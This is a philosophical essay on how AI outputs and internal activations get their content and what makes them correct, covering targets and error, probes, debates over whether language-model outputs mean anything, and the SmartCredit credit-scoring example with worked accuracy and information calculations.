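# Content and Correctness in AI Outputs and Internal Representations

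## What an output says, and what it is for it to be right

The content of a sentence, a picture or a thought is what it means or represents. Content determines what would make the item correct. For example, the sentence "the lesion is benign" is true if the lesion in question is benign, and false otherwise. Metasemantics tries to explain how things such as ink marks and brain states come to have content. This is an old question in the philosophy of language and mind, and philosophers now ask it about artificial neural networks too. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes metasemantics from semantics. His example is that it is a semantic fact that "+" means addition, and a metasemantic fact that it has this meaning because of how a community uses it.

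Anyone who calls an AI system's output wrong is assuming some view of its content. Suppose a hospital's image classifier labels photographs of skin lesions "benign" or "malignant", and it outputs "malignant" for a benign lesion. That output is false if it means "this lesion is malignant", but the same output may be true if it means "this resembles lesions labelled malignant", because a benign lesion can look like the cancers in the training photographs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) makes the same point about belief: whether a belief that today is sunny is true depends on the weather, but also on the belief being about sunshine rather than, say, heat.

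### Vehicle, content and target

The word on the screen is a vehicle, the physical or computational item that carries content. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference between vehicle and content with an adding machine. One mapping takes the machine's physical states to numerals, which are the vehicles, and a second takes the numerals to numbers, which are the contents. The machine adds if states that stand for n and m always cause it to go into a state that stands for n + m. The causal relations hold only among the vehicles. The lesion classifier can be described with the same two mappings. Its voltages realise an output, perhaps a 1, and the 1 stands for malignancy, or for a resemblance to certain photographs. The hardware would run exactly as before if the second mapping were replaced with another.

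The correctness condition of an output or internal state is how things would have to be for it to be correct. For a statement, this is its truth condition. The hospital no doubt wants "malignant" to mean that the lesion is malignant. That is the output's intended content, the content its designers, deployers or users want it to have, but the output may not actually have it.

The remaining basic term, "target", comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins's *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996). He describes a chess program that stores board positions as a matrix with one entry per square. To evaluate a line of play, the program needs a matrix for P2, the position the line leads to, but it constructs one for a different position, P3. Since P3 is a stalemate, the program treats the line as ending in stalemate and rejects one of its moves. The matrix represents P3 perfectly. The mistake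 is applying it to P2, which Cummins calls the matrix's target. He defines error as this kind of mismatch, in which the target does not satisfy the representation's content.

For a mismatch to be possible, content and target must be able to vary independently. If the content of the matrix determined its target, the target would be P3 and there would be no error. If the target determined the content, any matrix the program built at that point would represent P2, and again there would be no error. For Cummins, a representation's target depends on the job that producing it does on that occasion. A chess program may have a variable named CURRENT_POSITION, for example, and will treat whatever is stored there as the current position, whether or not that is correct. Similarly, the target of the lesion output is the lesion in the photograph now loaded. If a clerk files the word under another patient's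 name, it keeps its content but has a new target, and may turn out to be right.

An answer can be in error in this sense without being false. Cummins imagines a student who has to pick the best description of a finding about reading. The student picks the statement that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone. The statement is true, but the answer is wrong because the effect also holds for pronounceable non-words and another option covers both. Likewise, a program that writes "brown" in a diagnosis box is in error even if the lesion is brown. Still, Cummins counts applying a representation to a target as correct exactly when it is true that the representation fits that target. So an output that makes a statement about its target, as "malignant" does on either reading, is incorrect exactly when it is false.

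Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, does not dispute targets but objects to Cummins's account of content, on which a representation stands for whatever shares its structure. Millikan replies that any concrete object shares a structure with indefinitely many things, depending on which of its parts and relations one counts and how one pairs them off. For any chess position, some rule of reading would make the chess matrix represent it. She argues that the way the rest of the system is designed to read such matrices determines which rule applies. This seems hard to deny for output codes. If the classifier prints 1 for malignant and the booking software takes 1 to mean benign, examining the 1 alone will not show which reading is right.

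### Training, activations and probes

A neural network consists of layers of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a function to the sum and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. For an image classifier, the loss depends on how far the output is from the label that came with the photograph.

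Language models train on text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token given the tokens before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), often over trillions of words. The usual loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The resulting model continues text well but is bad at following instructions. In posttraining, developers fine-tune the model (train it further) on prompts with suitable responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, which favours outputs that are helpful, honest and harmless.

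Activations are the numbers that a network's units pass on while it processes an input. They change with each input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Chalmers suggests that activations would encode a system's current judgments and that weights would encode its standing beliefs, which are like the belief about the capital of France that a person still holds while asleep.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given property off another model's activations. To probe for the property of being a cat, Chalmers explains, researchers run pictures of cats and of other things through the network, record the activations, and train a classifier, usually a linear one, to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the classifier does very well, the activations carry information about cats. Chalmers also discusses an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), who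 trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could tell from its activations whether there was, for instance, a black tile on square e4. Researchers could probe the lesion classifier in the same way for the diameter of the lesion or the raggedness of its edge. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information but, as Millière and Buckner point out, it does not show that the model relies on it.

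### Four standards of correctness

"Correct" has at least four meanings for systems like these, and one output can pass by one standard and fail by another.

Suppose a language model in pretraining is given a clinical note that breaks off at "the lesion is", and the doctor who wrote the note mistakenly wrote "malignant" next. "Malignant" is then the right continuation, even though the diagnosis was wrong, because pretraining rewards only a match with the next token. It does not follow that the finished model's outputs are only ever about text. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does, and it ignores later training.

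To test an image classifier, a person labels each photograph of skin as benign or malignant, and the classifier's score is the share of photographs on which its output matches the label. If the person mislabeled a photograph, the classifier loses a point for being right about the skin. Checking a label match, like checking a next-token match, compares one vehicle with another, so a clerk who had no idea what "malignant" meant could do it.

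The same clerk could not check the output against the lesion, because that requires knowing what the lesion would have to be like for the output to be right, which is to know the output's content. When people call an output true or false, they usually mean that it matches or fails to match the world. By that standard, the output is true on one reading of "malignant" and false on the other.

The user's purpose also matters. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 lesions are malignant. One classifier flags 120 lesions, including all 20 cancers, and gets 90 per cent of the cases right. Another flags only 15, all of them cancers, and gets 99.5 per cent right but misses five cancers. A screening clinic might well prefer the first. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about animals that represent predators: fleeing from a harmless creature does an animal much less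 harm than failing to flee from a dangerous one, so a bias towards false alarms can be useful.

This kind of usefulness belongs more to the policy than to any single output. In *More about Error*, a chapter of the same 1996 book, Cummins considers a field mouse whose quick recognition system mistakes many crows for hawks but never a hawk for a crow. This system may serve the mouse better than a slower, more accurate one. But the mouse still wastes time and energy whenever it mistakes a crow for a hawk, just as the false "malignant" still puts the patient through a biopsy. Cummins concludes that accuracy and effectiveness need separate definitions. If "accurate" just meant "effective", nobody could state the fact that accuracy sometimes takes too much time and effort to be worth pursuing.

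### Two families of accounts

What determines the content of an output or a pattern of activations? *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives two possible answers for an activation vector, the list of numbers in a layer. The vector's content might depend on its relation to inputs from the environment or on its relation to behaviour.

Content-based accounts hold that a state represents because of what it stands for or carries information about. A state carries information about a thing when the two reliably go together. On such an account, certain neurons in the visual system represent edges because they fire when there are edges in view, and the classifier's output "malignant" represents whatever it reliably goes with, whether cancer or a certain look. Baker and colleagues show that information alone can't account for misrepresentation. A person who puts on glasses that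 flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side of things. Her visual states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so an account based only on information can't say that they misrepresent it. Such accounts also face the disjunction problem. If small foxes sometimes set off a state that cats usually set off, the state might mean "cat or small fox" and never be wrong.

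Use-based accounts determine what a state represents by how the system, or the people around it, use that state. If a researcher amplifies a pattern of activations and the model starts talking about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. In the hospital, a nurse sees "malignant" and books a biopsy. The biopsy makes sense whether the output means that the patient has cancer or that the case strongly resembles past cancers, so use may not settle which it means. Chalmers thinks that use-based theories often leave content unsettled in this way, that informational ones do badly with abstract concepts such as democracy, and that philosophers increasingly combine the two. Egan lets the theorist's own purposes settle the choice. Someone explaining how a frog survives may say that its visual state represents a fly, while someone explaining how its eyes work may prefer "small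 dark moving thing". By that reasoning, a doctor and an engineer could both be justified in interpreting "malignant" differently.

### Three claims

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a single output can have content and still be false, that we can identify what an output says without checking whether it is true, and that a system could have content while being wrong about most things.

Hardly anyone disputes that an output can have a content and still be false. This is misrepresentation, which differs from having no content or a different one. Even a sceptic who thinks that "malignant" has only the content that the hospital staff give it can agree that what they read on the screen is sometimes false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent. Egan lists this capacity among the widely accepted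 constraints on a theory of content, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, require any good metasemantics for neural networks to explain it. The dispute is over which theories can meet this requirement.

It is less clear whether we can identify content without checking truth. A doctor can understand the word "malignant" in a report before seeing the lesion because she already knows the language, but activations have no established meanings to look up. Li and colleagues needed to know where the black tiles really were to train their Othello probes. A trained probe can be run on a new board without checking whether its reading is true, but its training relied on the true positions. According to Cummins, most theories of content, including causal theories, specify conditions under which a representation is applied correctly, and then identify its content with whatever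 it is applied to under those conditions. If he is right, then on those theories we must settle what counts as correct application before we can identify content.

Any one output can be false, but it doesn't follow that most of them can be, just as any runner in a race may finish slower than the average but not all of them can. Suppose a classifier outputs "malignant" for nearly every benign lesion and "benign" for nearly every cancer. If the words have their English meanings, it is wrong in 970 of 1,000 cases. But the two outputs may have swapped meanings, in which case it is right 97 per cent of the time. The outputs carry the same information about the lesions on either reading, so that information can't settle which is correct. The principle of charity, which tells an interpreter to assign contents that make a system largely right or reasonable, supports the swap, while the English meanings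 of the words support the reading on which the classifier is usually wrong. If the outputs had no connection with malignancy at all, only the English words could make them about cancer.

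## What fixes the meaning of a model's words, labels and scores

The sentence "Paris is in Germany" is false, but anyone who reads English can understand it without looking at a map. It means the same thing in a child's homework, on a misprinted poster and, it seems, on a chatbot's screen, because its words have public meanings. English speakers used "Paris" for a certain city and "Germany" for a certain country long before anyone typed the sentence.

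If a language model's sentences have their public meanings, a reader can easily separate their meaning from their correctness, because anyone who knows the language can understand them before checking them against the facts. The sentences would keep their meanings even if most of them were false. An engineer could train a chatbot to name the wrong country for every city, and its answers would still be about cities and countries.

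Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's words mean anything. Marks shaped like a sentence can be meaningless. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling across a beach happens to trace a line that looks like writing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, supposes that the line reads "Nero played while Rome burned". The ant has not said anything about Nero. Grindrod asks whether language models are like the ant or like ordinary speakers, and treats this as a separate question from whether they are intelligent or conscious.

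### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) makes the best-known case for grouping models with the ant. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict one speaker's replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. This works for small talk. Then the remaining speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to suggest because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from form (the marks themselves) cannot learn what the marks mean. They argue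 that the octopus's earlier replies made sense only because the person reading them supplied the meaning.

The bear example is a weaker test than it looks. Chatbots today give sensible advice about bears because they learn from a great deal of writing about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Grindrod also points out that a statistical analysis of form can recover information that nobody explicitly put in the data. In one well-known set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), "man" differs from "woman" in roughly the same way as "king" differs from "queen". Probes can also identify parts of speech, and which phrases refer to the same thing, from the vectors of a language model called BERT. So a model trained only on text may still have some access to meaning. But these are all relations between words, and they don't explain how any of the words comes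 to be about a bear.

The thought experiment also conflates what the octopus understands with what its messages mean. A person who copies a sentence in a language she can't read doesn't understand it, but the sentence she has written still means something. Showing that a model's outputs mean nothing therefore requires an argument about the outputs themselves, not just about what the model understands.

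### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' outputs have no meaning. Their reasons are that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, and everyone but Sita can see this, so her listeners naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

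Other expressions work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman may be wearing the glasses, and they may belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130-centimetre five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that unless a speaker intends one of the possible interpretations, there is no fact about what the sentence means.

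They argue that every sentence needs a speaker's intention to fix its meaning, even one that doesn't seem ambiguous. Every sentence is ambiguous in the relevant sense, because marks have no meaning of their own and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car in British English, so the speaker's intention has to determine which English she is speaking. Her choice is limited, since in Toronto she can't mean the back of a car when she has no reason to think her listeners would realise it. But without any intention, nothing would determine which language's conventions apply to the marks.

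These intentions don't have to be conscious or elaborate. Sita has one concept for the mammal and another for the piece of sports equipment. If the thought that led her to speak contained the mammal concept, she intended the mammal, even if she couldn't explain this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call such intentions implicit.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that a model couldn't have implicit intentions too. Software cuts the text into tokens according to how often strings of letters occur, so the tokens need not match the units that carry meaning. The word "bat" receives the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as encoding language. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about tokens. When Sita tells someone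 how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on what she remembers about the trains, whereas a model draws on what it has stored about which tokens go together.

The point about "bat" holds only for the word's starting vector. As Grindrod explains, the networks behind current language models replace each word's starting vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors around it, and repeat this over many layers. After a few layers, the "bat" in a sentence about caves and the "bat" in a sentence about cricket have different vectors. The point about training comes close to the redescription fallacy. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, but the same is true of any set of firing neurons, and they don't conclude that Sita has no concepts. They need to identify something that gives her concepts their content but could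 not give content to a model's vectors.

Another reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is that some words get their meaning from their role in reasoning and need no contact with the world. This is most plausible for logical words. On this view, to mean "and" by a word is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". A model whose inputs and outputs conform to these rules would then mean "and" by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can conform to the same pattern. An AND-gate gives a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high, but that doesn't make its output mean anything. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already stand for things that can be true or false, and they deny that a model's outputs do. This seems right, but it only shows that the meaning of logical words depends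 on the meaning of other words, so the dispute is still about words such as "bat" and "Paris".

If the argument succeeds, "Paris is in Germany" on a chatbot's screen has no meaning, so it is not false. To explain how people still learn from chatbots, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote the words. For example, someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and reads that a bat is a mammal and can fly. She takes "bat" to mean the animal because only then is the answer relevant to her question, and because the other reading would make it obviously false. On their account, readers should choose the interpretation they can expect to give them the most knowledge or true belief.

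So even on this view, there is a content to assess, and it can be false. Truth is now one criterion for choosing that content, though it is unclear how much weight it needs. If the chatbot had replied that a penguin is a mammal and can fly, the reader would know what content to attribute, because the question was about flying mammals. She would not look for a sense of "penguin" that made the answer true.

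### Borrowing meaning from a community

People can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), base their case that models' words can refer on this fact. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of the supporting example, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is about Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. Although her only belief about Peano is wrong, the name still refers to him when she uses it because she got it from people who use it for him.

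Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models get their words in the same way. They say the training text, which Bender and Koller describe as mere form, consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", and that those histories are enough for reference. If they are right, a model could refer to Peano even if everything it wrote about him were false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who traced a name's reference through a chain of speakers back to when someone first gave the name. Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection. They say that any such intention must be very slight, since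 many speakers couldn't put it into words, and that it might be no more than a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see none against it either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention would not determine whether "bat" refers to the mammal or the cricket bat, and that models lack even implicit intentions.

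The example of a person who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" may not do much to show that a model needs intentions to refer. The owner needs a new intention to break with the old use of the name, and without such a break the old use might continue. A model that prints "Napoleon" in reply to a question about Waterloo has not given the name to anything else, so the name might still refer to the emperor.

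Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although the photocopier intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) suggest that a model's outputs have a derived meaning in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and print the same strings, so what the words mean makes no difference to what the model prints. But if Carson had written the same text in English*, the photocopier would also have made the same marks, and the copy would have meant something else. This indifference to meaning therefore can't be what separates a photocopy from a model's output. A more important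 difference is that a model puts together sentences that nobody has written before.

Grindrod thinks that these new sentences can have meaning because they draw on an existing linguistic system, as nearly everything people say does. Intentions may have been needed to set up the conventions of English, but it doesn't follow that every later use of those conventions needs one. Grindrod develops the idea with two theories of language.

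The philosopher Gareth Evans held that each name has a public practice around it, with a body of information that people associate with the thing named. Some of the information may be wrong. "Producers" deal with the thing directly and can add to the information, while "consumers" only pick it up and use it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but can still use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod argues that language models are also consumers. They have stored the information that goes with a name and can rephrase or expand on it, and models with only pretraining have shown promising results at sorting the names in a text into people, places and organisations. Models are never producers, which concedes part of Bender and Koller's view, because words stay connected to the world only through people.

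Evans himself thought that a speaker must intend to take part in one naming practice rather than another. Grindrod leaves out this condition and admits that something else must then settle which Muhammad or Paris an output is about. One proposal is that the rest of the conversation, including what comes after the output, can settle it.

Grindrod's other theory is Millikan's, which doesn't require the speaker to have any particular state of mind. On her view, people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something for both speaker and hearer. Declarative sentences serve to give hearers beliefs. They do this through a mapping between sentences and possible states of affairs, which gives them their truth conditions. A particular sentence has its meaning because of that history, even when nobody believes it. The history of the word "Nero" doesn't help explain the ant's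 trail, which is a coincidence, but it does help explain why a model prints the word, because the model has learned from an enormous number of past uses. Grindrod denies that the same is true of a program that chooses each word based only on the previous one, since such a program picks up too little of what guides people's use. Grindrod does not say how much would be enough.

The argument that a model's outputs are meaningless seems to fall short of its conclusion. Its best evidence is ambiguity, which the question and the surrounding words remove in most outputs. Where they don't, the output has several candidate meanings rather than none. Grindrod concedes that words such as "that" remain difficult, because people often settle what such words refer to by pointing, or by other cues to which a language model has little access.

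### SmartCredit

Knowing English is less help in interpreting an output that is only a label or a number. The phrase "high risk" doesn't specify what the risk is, what period it covers, or what level counts as high. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, build their account of AI content around a similar case. Lucie applies for a mortgage on her bank's website. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550 out of 1,000, and another part of the system rejects her application. When she asks what 550 means, the bank tells her that it represents how creditworthy she is, and she then asks what makes it mean that.

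The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. She watches her data, a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, pass through the layers until the network outputs 550. None of this explains why the number is about credit. With different training examples, the same program might have estimated her politics or her favourite films.

The inner workings of some programs do seem to fix what their output means, though the words printed may matter more than Cappelen and Dever allow. They describe a few lines of code that divide 5009 by each smaller number from 2 upwards, find no exact divisor and print "5009 is a prime number". They say that the way the program produced this output makes it mean that 5009 is prime, because being prime is just having no such divisor. But suppose the programmer had swapped the two possible messages by mistake, so that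 the same calculation led to "5009 is not a prime number". Most people would say that the program had a bug and that its output was false, not that the output meant that 5009 is prime.

Nobody can tell such a story about SmartCredit's 150,000 connections. Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is looking in the wrong place. A dollar bill's value depends on how people treat it, so nobody finds out what makes it valuable by examining its threads or molecules. Content likewise depends partly on a system's history and surroundings, a view philosophers call externalism.

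Cappelen and Dever adapt Kripke's chain of speakers to the verdict "high risk". In Kripke's account, someone first attaches a word to a thing, perhaps by pointing, and others then pass the word on. SmartCredit has never pointed at a risky borrower, and it doesn't intend to use words as its programmers do. But they argue that its training "anchors" the verdict to the property of being high risk, because programmers label many past cases "high risk" or "low risk" and train the network to match the labels. After training, the verdict is wrong if the network applies it to someone who doesn't have that property.

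This leaves open exactly what the model's verdict means. Suppose a programmer called Pat goes through the bank's records and labels people who defaulted "high risk" and people who repaid "low risk", but mistakenly labels three people who repaid, A, B and C, "high risk". If the verdict means whatever all the cases with that label have in common, it may mean "high risk, or one of A, B and C", which makes Pat's mistakes part of the meaning. If it means what Pat intended the label to mark, those three labels are wrong. Pat also makes up some borrowers to get more data. There is no fact about whether an imaginary borrower is high risk, only about whether Pat would think so, so perhaps the verdict means "Pat would think this borrower is high risk".

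The scoring method used in training could also affect what SmartCredit's verdict means. SmartCredit produces probabilities, and Cappelen and Dever compare two ways to score them. The Brier score squares the distance between the probability and the right answer, while log-loss is the logarithmic loss used in pretraining. Suppose that a borrower is high risk and the network puts the chance of this at 0.001 instead of 0.01. The Brier penalty rises by less than 2 per cent, but the log-loss penalty rises by 50 per cent, so log-loss does more to discourage very confident mistakes. If SmartCredit tends to make such mistakes about bitcoin speculators, then perhaps its verdict means "high risk" after training with one score and "bitcoin speculator, or high risk without being one" after training with the other. Cappelen and Dever choose between such interpretations by asking which would give the people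 using SmartCredit the most knowledge.

Some numbers raise none of these difficulties because a profession has already agreed how to read them. Suppose a program predicts a protein's shape and prints three numbers for each atom. Biologists read these as positions in space, in units they settled on before the program existed. On that reading, the output misrepresents the protein if it shows a tight coil where the real chain is loose, and people would call the coil a hallucination. Someone who read the numbers only as a sample of the patterns in the training data would find nothing wrong with them. The biologists' convention determines what the output means, regardless of how often the program is right. SmartCredit's verdict has no such precise convention.

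### Contents that no human has

In the book, Cappelen and Dever try to explain how "high risk" could mean high risk. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they consider whether such an output might mean something for which people have no words. Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather reports, court rulings, traffic data and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor and gives as instances some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may turn out to be a familiar parasite, or it may be something that cuts across every category people use.

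This could happen even when the output is in English. They say a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" could "be using our words to express its contents". GPT-3, an early large language model, might even have expressed contents with no truth conditions, such as complicated constraints on probabilities. Such an output would be neither true nor false, so people would have to assess it in some other way.

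Even if a system can get its content differently from how humans do, there must be limits on how, or anything could mean anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs and follows no conventions, Alex replies that rocks get their content differently, from the positions of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever answer that not just any property can give rise to content, and that the crystals' positions can't explain why the rock should have one truth condition rather than another. Anyone who credits a system with alien content has to show that the content helps explain something, such as how well the system performs the task people gave it.

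If there were such contents, people might understand them by finding a similar or overlapping human content. They might also try to adopt the content with a new word, such as "gloobish". They could simply define "gloobish" as "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", but this would tell people no more than quoting the system would, and they could not check a flash against the world because they would not know what to look for. For "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, they would have to stand in the right relation to the system's usage, and nobody knows what that relation is.

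This worry applies more strongly to the data-mining system than to SmartCredit. The bank's letter to Lucie is in English, and people at the bank decided what it should say, so the letter can be false even if the number inside the network can't be true or false.

### One set of verdicts, two accuracy scores

Suppose that SmartCredit labels 200 of 1,000 applicants "high risk" and the other 800 "low risk", and that the bank lends to everyone as a trial. Within 24 months, 130 of the 200 default, and so do 30 of the 800. If "high risk" means "will default within 24 months" and "low risk" means "will not default within that time", SmartCredit was wrong about 70 people in the first group and 30 in the second, so it is 90 per cent accurate.

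The bank also asks its loan officers to review the same files without seeing SmartCredit's verdicts. The officers judge 175 of SmartCredit's 200 high-risk applicants to be high risk, along with 15 of the other 800. If "high risk" means "a loan officer would call this applicant high risk", SmartCredit was wrong about 25 people in the first group and 15 in the second, which makes it 96 per cent accurate.

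Both readings apply to the same verdicts. Until someone settles what "high risk" means, SmartCredit doesn't have an accuracy, because its verdicts could be compared with various other lists. The choice of reading affects which verdicts are true as well as how many. Since 100 verdicts are false on the first reading and only 40 on the second, at least 60 are false on the first and true on the second. Lucie's could be one of them, if the loan officers would have turned her down and she would have repaid.

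Choosing the reading that makes SmartCredit most accurate is a bad rule. One possible reading is "SmartCredit's calculation puts this applicant above the bank's cut-off for risk". On that reading, all 1,000 verdicts are true, and so is every verdict SmartCredit will ever give, unless the printing goes wrong. The rule would always favour a reading like this, so SmartCredit could never be wrong about anybody. The disjunction problem has the same result.

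The rule would still fail if it excluded readings that mention SmartCredit. Suppose the loan officers become much stricter next year, while SmartCredit and the borrowers stay the same. The default reading might then get the higher score. If so, the rule would imply that "high risk" had changed its meaning, even though nobody had changed how they used the verdict. The rule would also make it hard to discover that one system is worse than another, because the worse system could be assigned a reading that is easier to satisfy.

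A high score can still be evidence about a system's history. The 96 per cent suggests that SmartCredit learned to imitate loan officers. Cappelen and Dever describe its training in two ways. When they introduce SmartCredit, it learns from credit scores that human assessors gave in the past, but Pat's labels record who defaulted. If the verdict means what cases with the same label have in common, the first description suggests that it is about the loan officers' opinion, and Pat's labels suggest that it is about default. If it means what the labellers had in mind, it may be about default under both descriptions, because the assessors were presumably trying to judge who would repay.

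In English, a borrower who repays may still have been a high risk, so neither of the two readings quite matches what "high risk" means. If the verdict means that the applicant has, say, at least a 30 per cent chance of defaulting, a single repayment doesn't show that it was false, and the bank would have to look at groups. Of the applicants SmartCredit rated high risk, 65 per cent defaulted, against fewer than 4 per cent of the others. Those figures fit the verdicts well, but they don't show how many of the 1,000 verdicts were correct. It also isn't clear on this reading that Pat mislabelled A, B and C, who may have been high risks who were lucky.

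### Who may choose

The designers of SmartCredit have an obvious claim to say what its verdicts mean, since they chose the labels and the scoring. But if they wanted to predict default and trained the network on loan officers' opinions, they may have built something that predicts those opinions, even if its manual describes it as predicting default. The bank also has a claim, because it acts on the verdicts. It refuses loans to people it expects not to repay, so if a loan officer would have called Lucie high risk, that is a reason to refuse her only if loan officers are good at telling who will repay. The clerk who reads the screen will probably take the words in their ordinary sense, and so will Lucie.

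Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that there is nothing here to discover, and that we should choose the reading we expect to learn the most from. That choice depends heavily on who "we" are. A bank deciding whether to stop employing loan officers may learn most from the loan officer reading, but Lucie wants to know whether the bank has misjudged her, and she may learn more from a different reading.

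Their condition on ordinary speakers is more useful here. A speaker can't mean something by her words that her audience has no way of recognising. Suppose the bank writes to Lucie that she is high risk, but privately means that a loan officer would call her that. She will understand that the bank thinks she may well not repay, and the bank knows she will read it that way. It can't claim to have meant the other thing unless it told her. So the bank may choose what its verdicts mean, but it has to choose before it counts the errors, since otherwise it could pick whichever meaning made the system look most accurate. It also has to tell everyone who will read the verdicts, including the people they are about.

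Lucie needs to know the definition in order to object to the verdict, even if she has no say in choosing it. If the verdict is a prediction that she will default, she could challenge it with evidence of her savings and her record of paying bills. If it is about what loan officers would say, that evidence matters only if it would change a loan officer's mind. Cappelen and Dever note that European data protection law gives people in her position a right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. The bank has shown her the calculation that led to 550, but she still can't tell whether the number is wrong.

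## Why causes and structure alone do not settle content

The bank can decide what "high risk" means and tell everyone who reads the verdict, but nobody has decided what the activations inside SmartCredit or any other network mean. If a pattern of activations represents something, its content has to come from facts about the network and its surroundings. The simplest account of this content is that a state means whatever reliably causes it, so a state means "dog" if dogs reliably cause it.

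### The most informative content

One way to make "reliably" precise is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it in terms of entropy, the average surprise of finding out a variable's value. A variable with two equally likely values, like the toss of a fair coin, has an entropy of 1 bit. A variable whose value is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between a state R and a variable Z is

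I(R;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|R)

where H(Z) is the entropy of Z, and H(Z|R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who knows R. If R and Z are independent, all the uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 0.

Suppose an image classifier has an internal state R. We show the classifier 100 photographs of dogs and 100 of foxes, and R fires for every dog and for the ten foxes photographed at dusk. Before we check R, a dog and a fox are equally likely, so H(Z), the uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a dog, is 1 bit. If R doesn't fire, the animal is certainly a fox. If R fires, which happens for 110 of the 200 photographs, the chance of a dog is 100/110, which leaves about 0.44 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty over all the photographs is 0.55 × 0.44, or about 0.24 bits, so R carries about 0.76 bits of information about whether there is a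 dog.

Now let Z be whether the photograph shows either a dog or a fox at dusk. This is true of 110 photographs and false of 90, so H(Z) is about 0.99 bits. R fires in exactly those 110 cases, so it carries all 0.99 bits of information about Z. If R means whatever it carries the most information about, it means "dog or fox at dusk" rather than "dog". R was then right about all 200 animals, including the ten it got wrong if it means "dog".

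Anything that makes a state fire by mistake is also one of its causes, so a causal theory has no reason to exclude it from the state's content. This is the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) traces to the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

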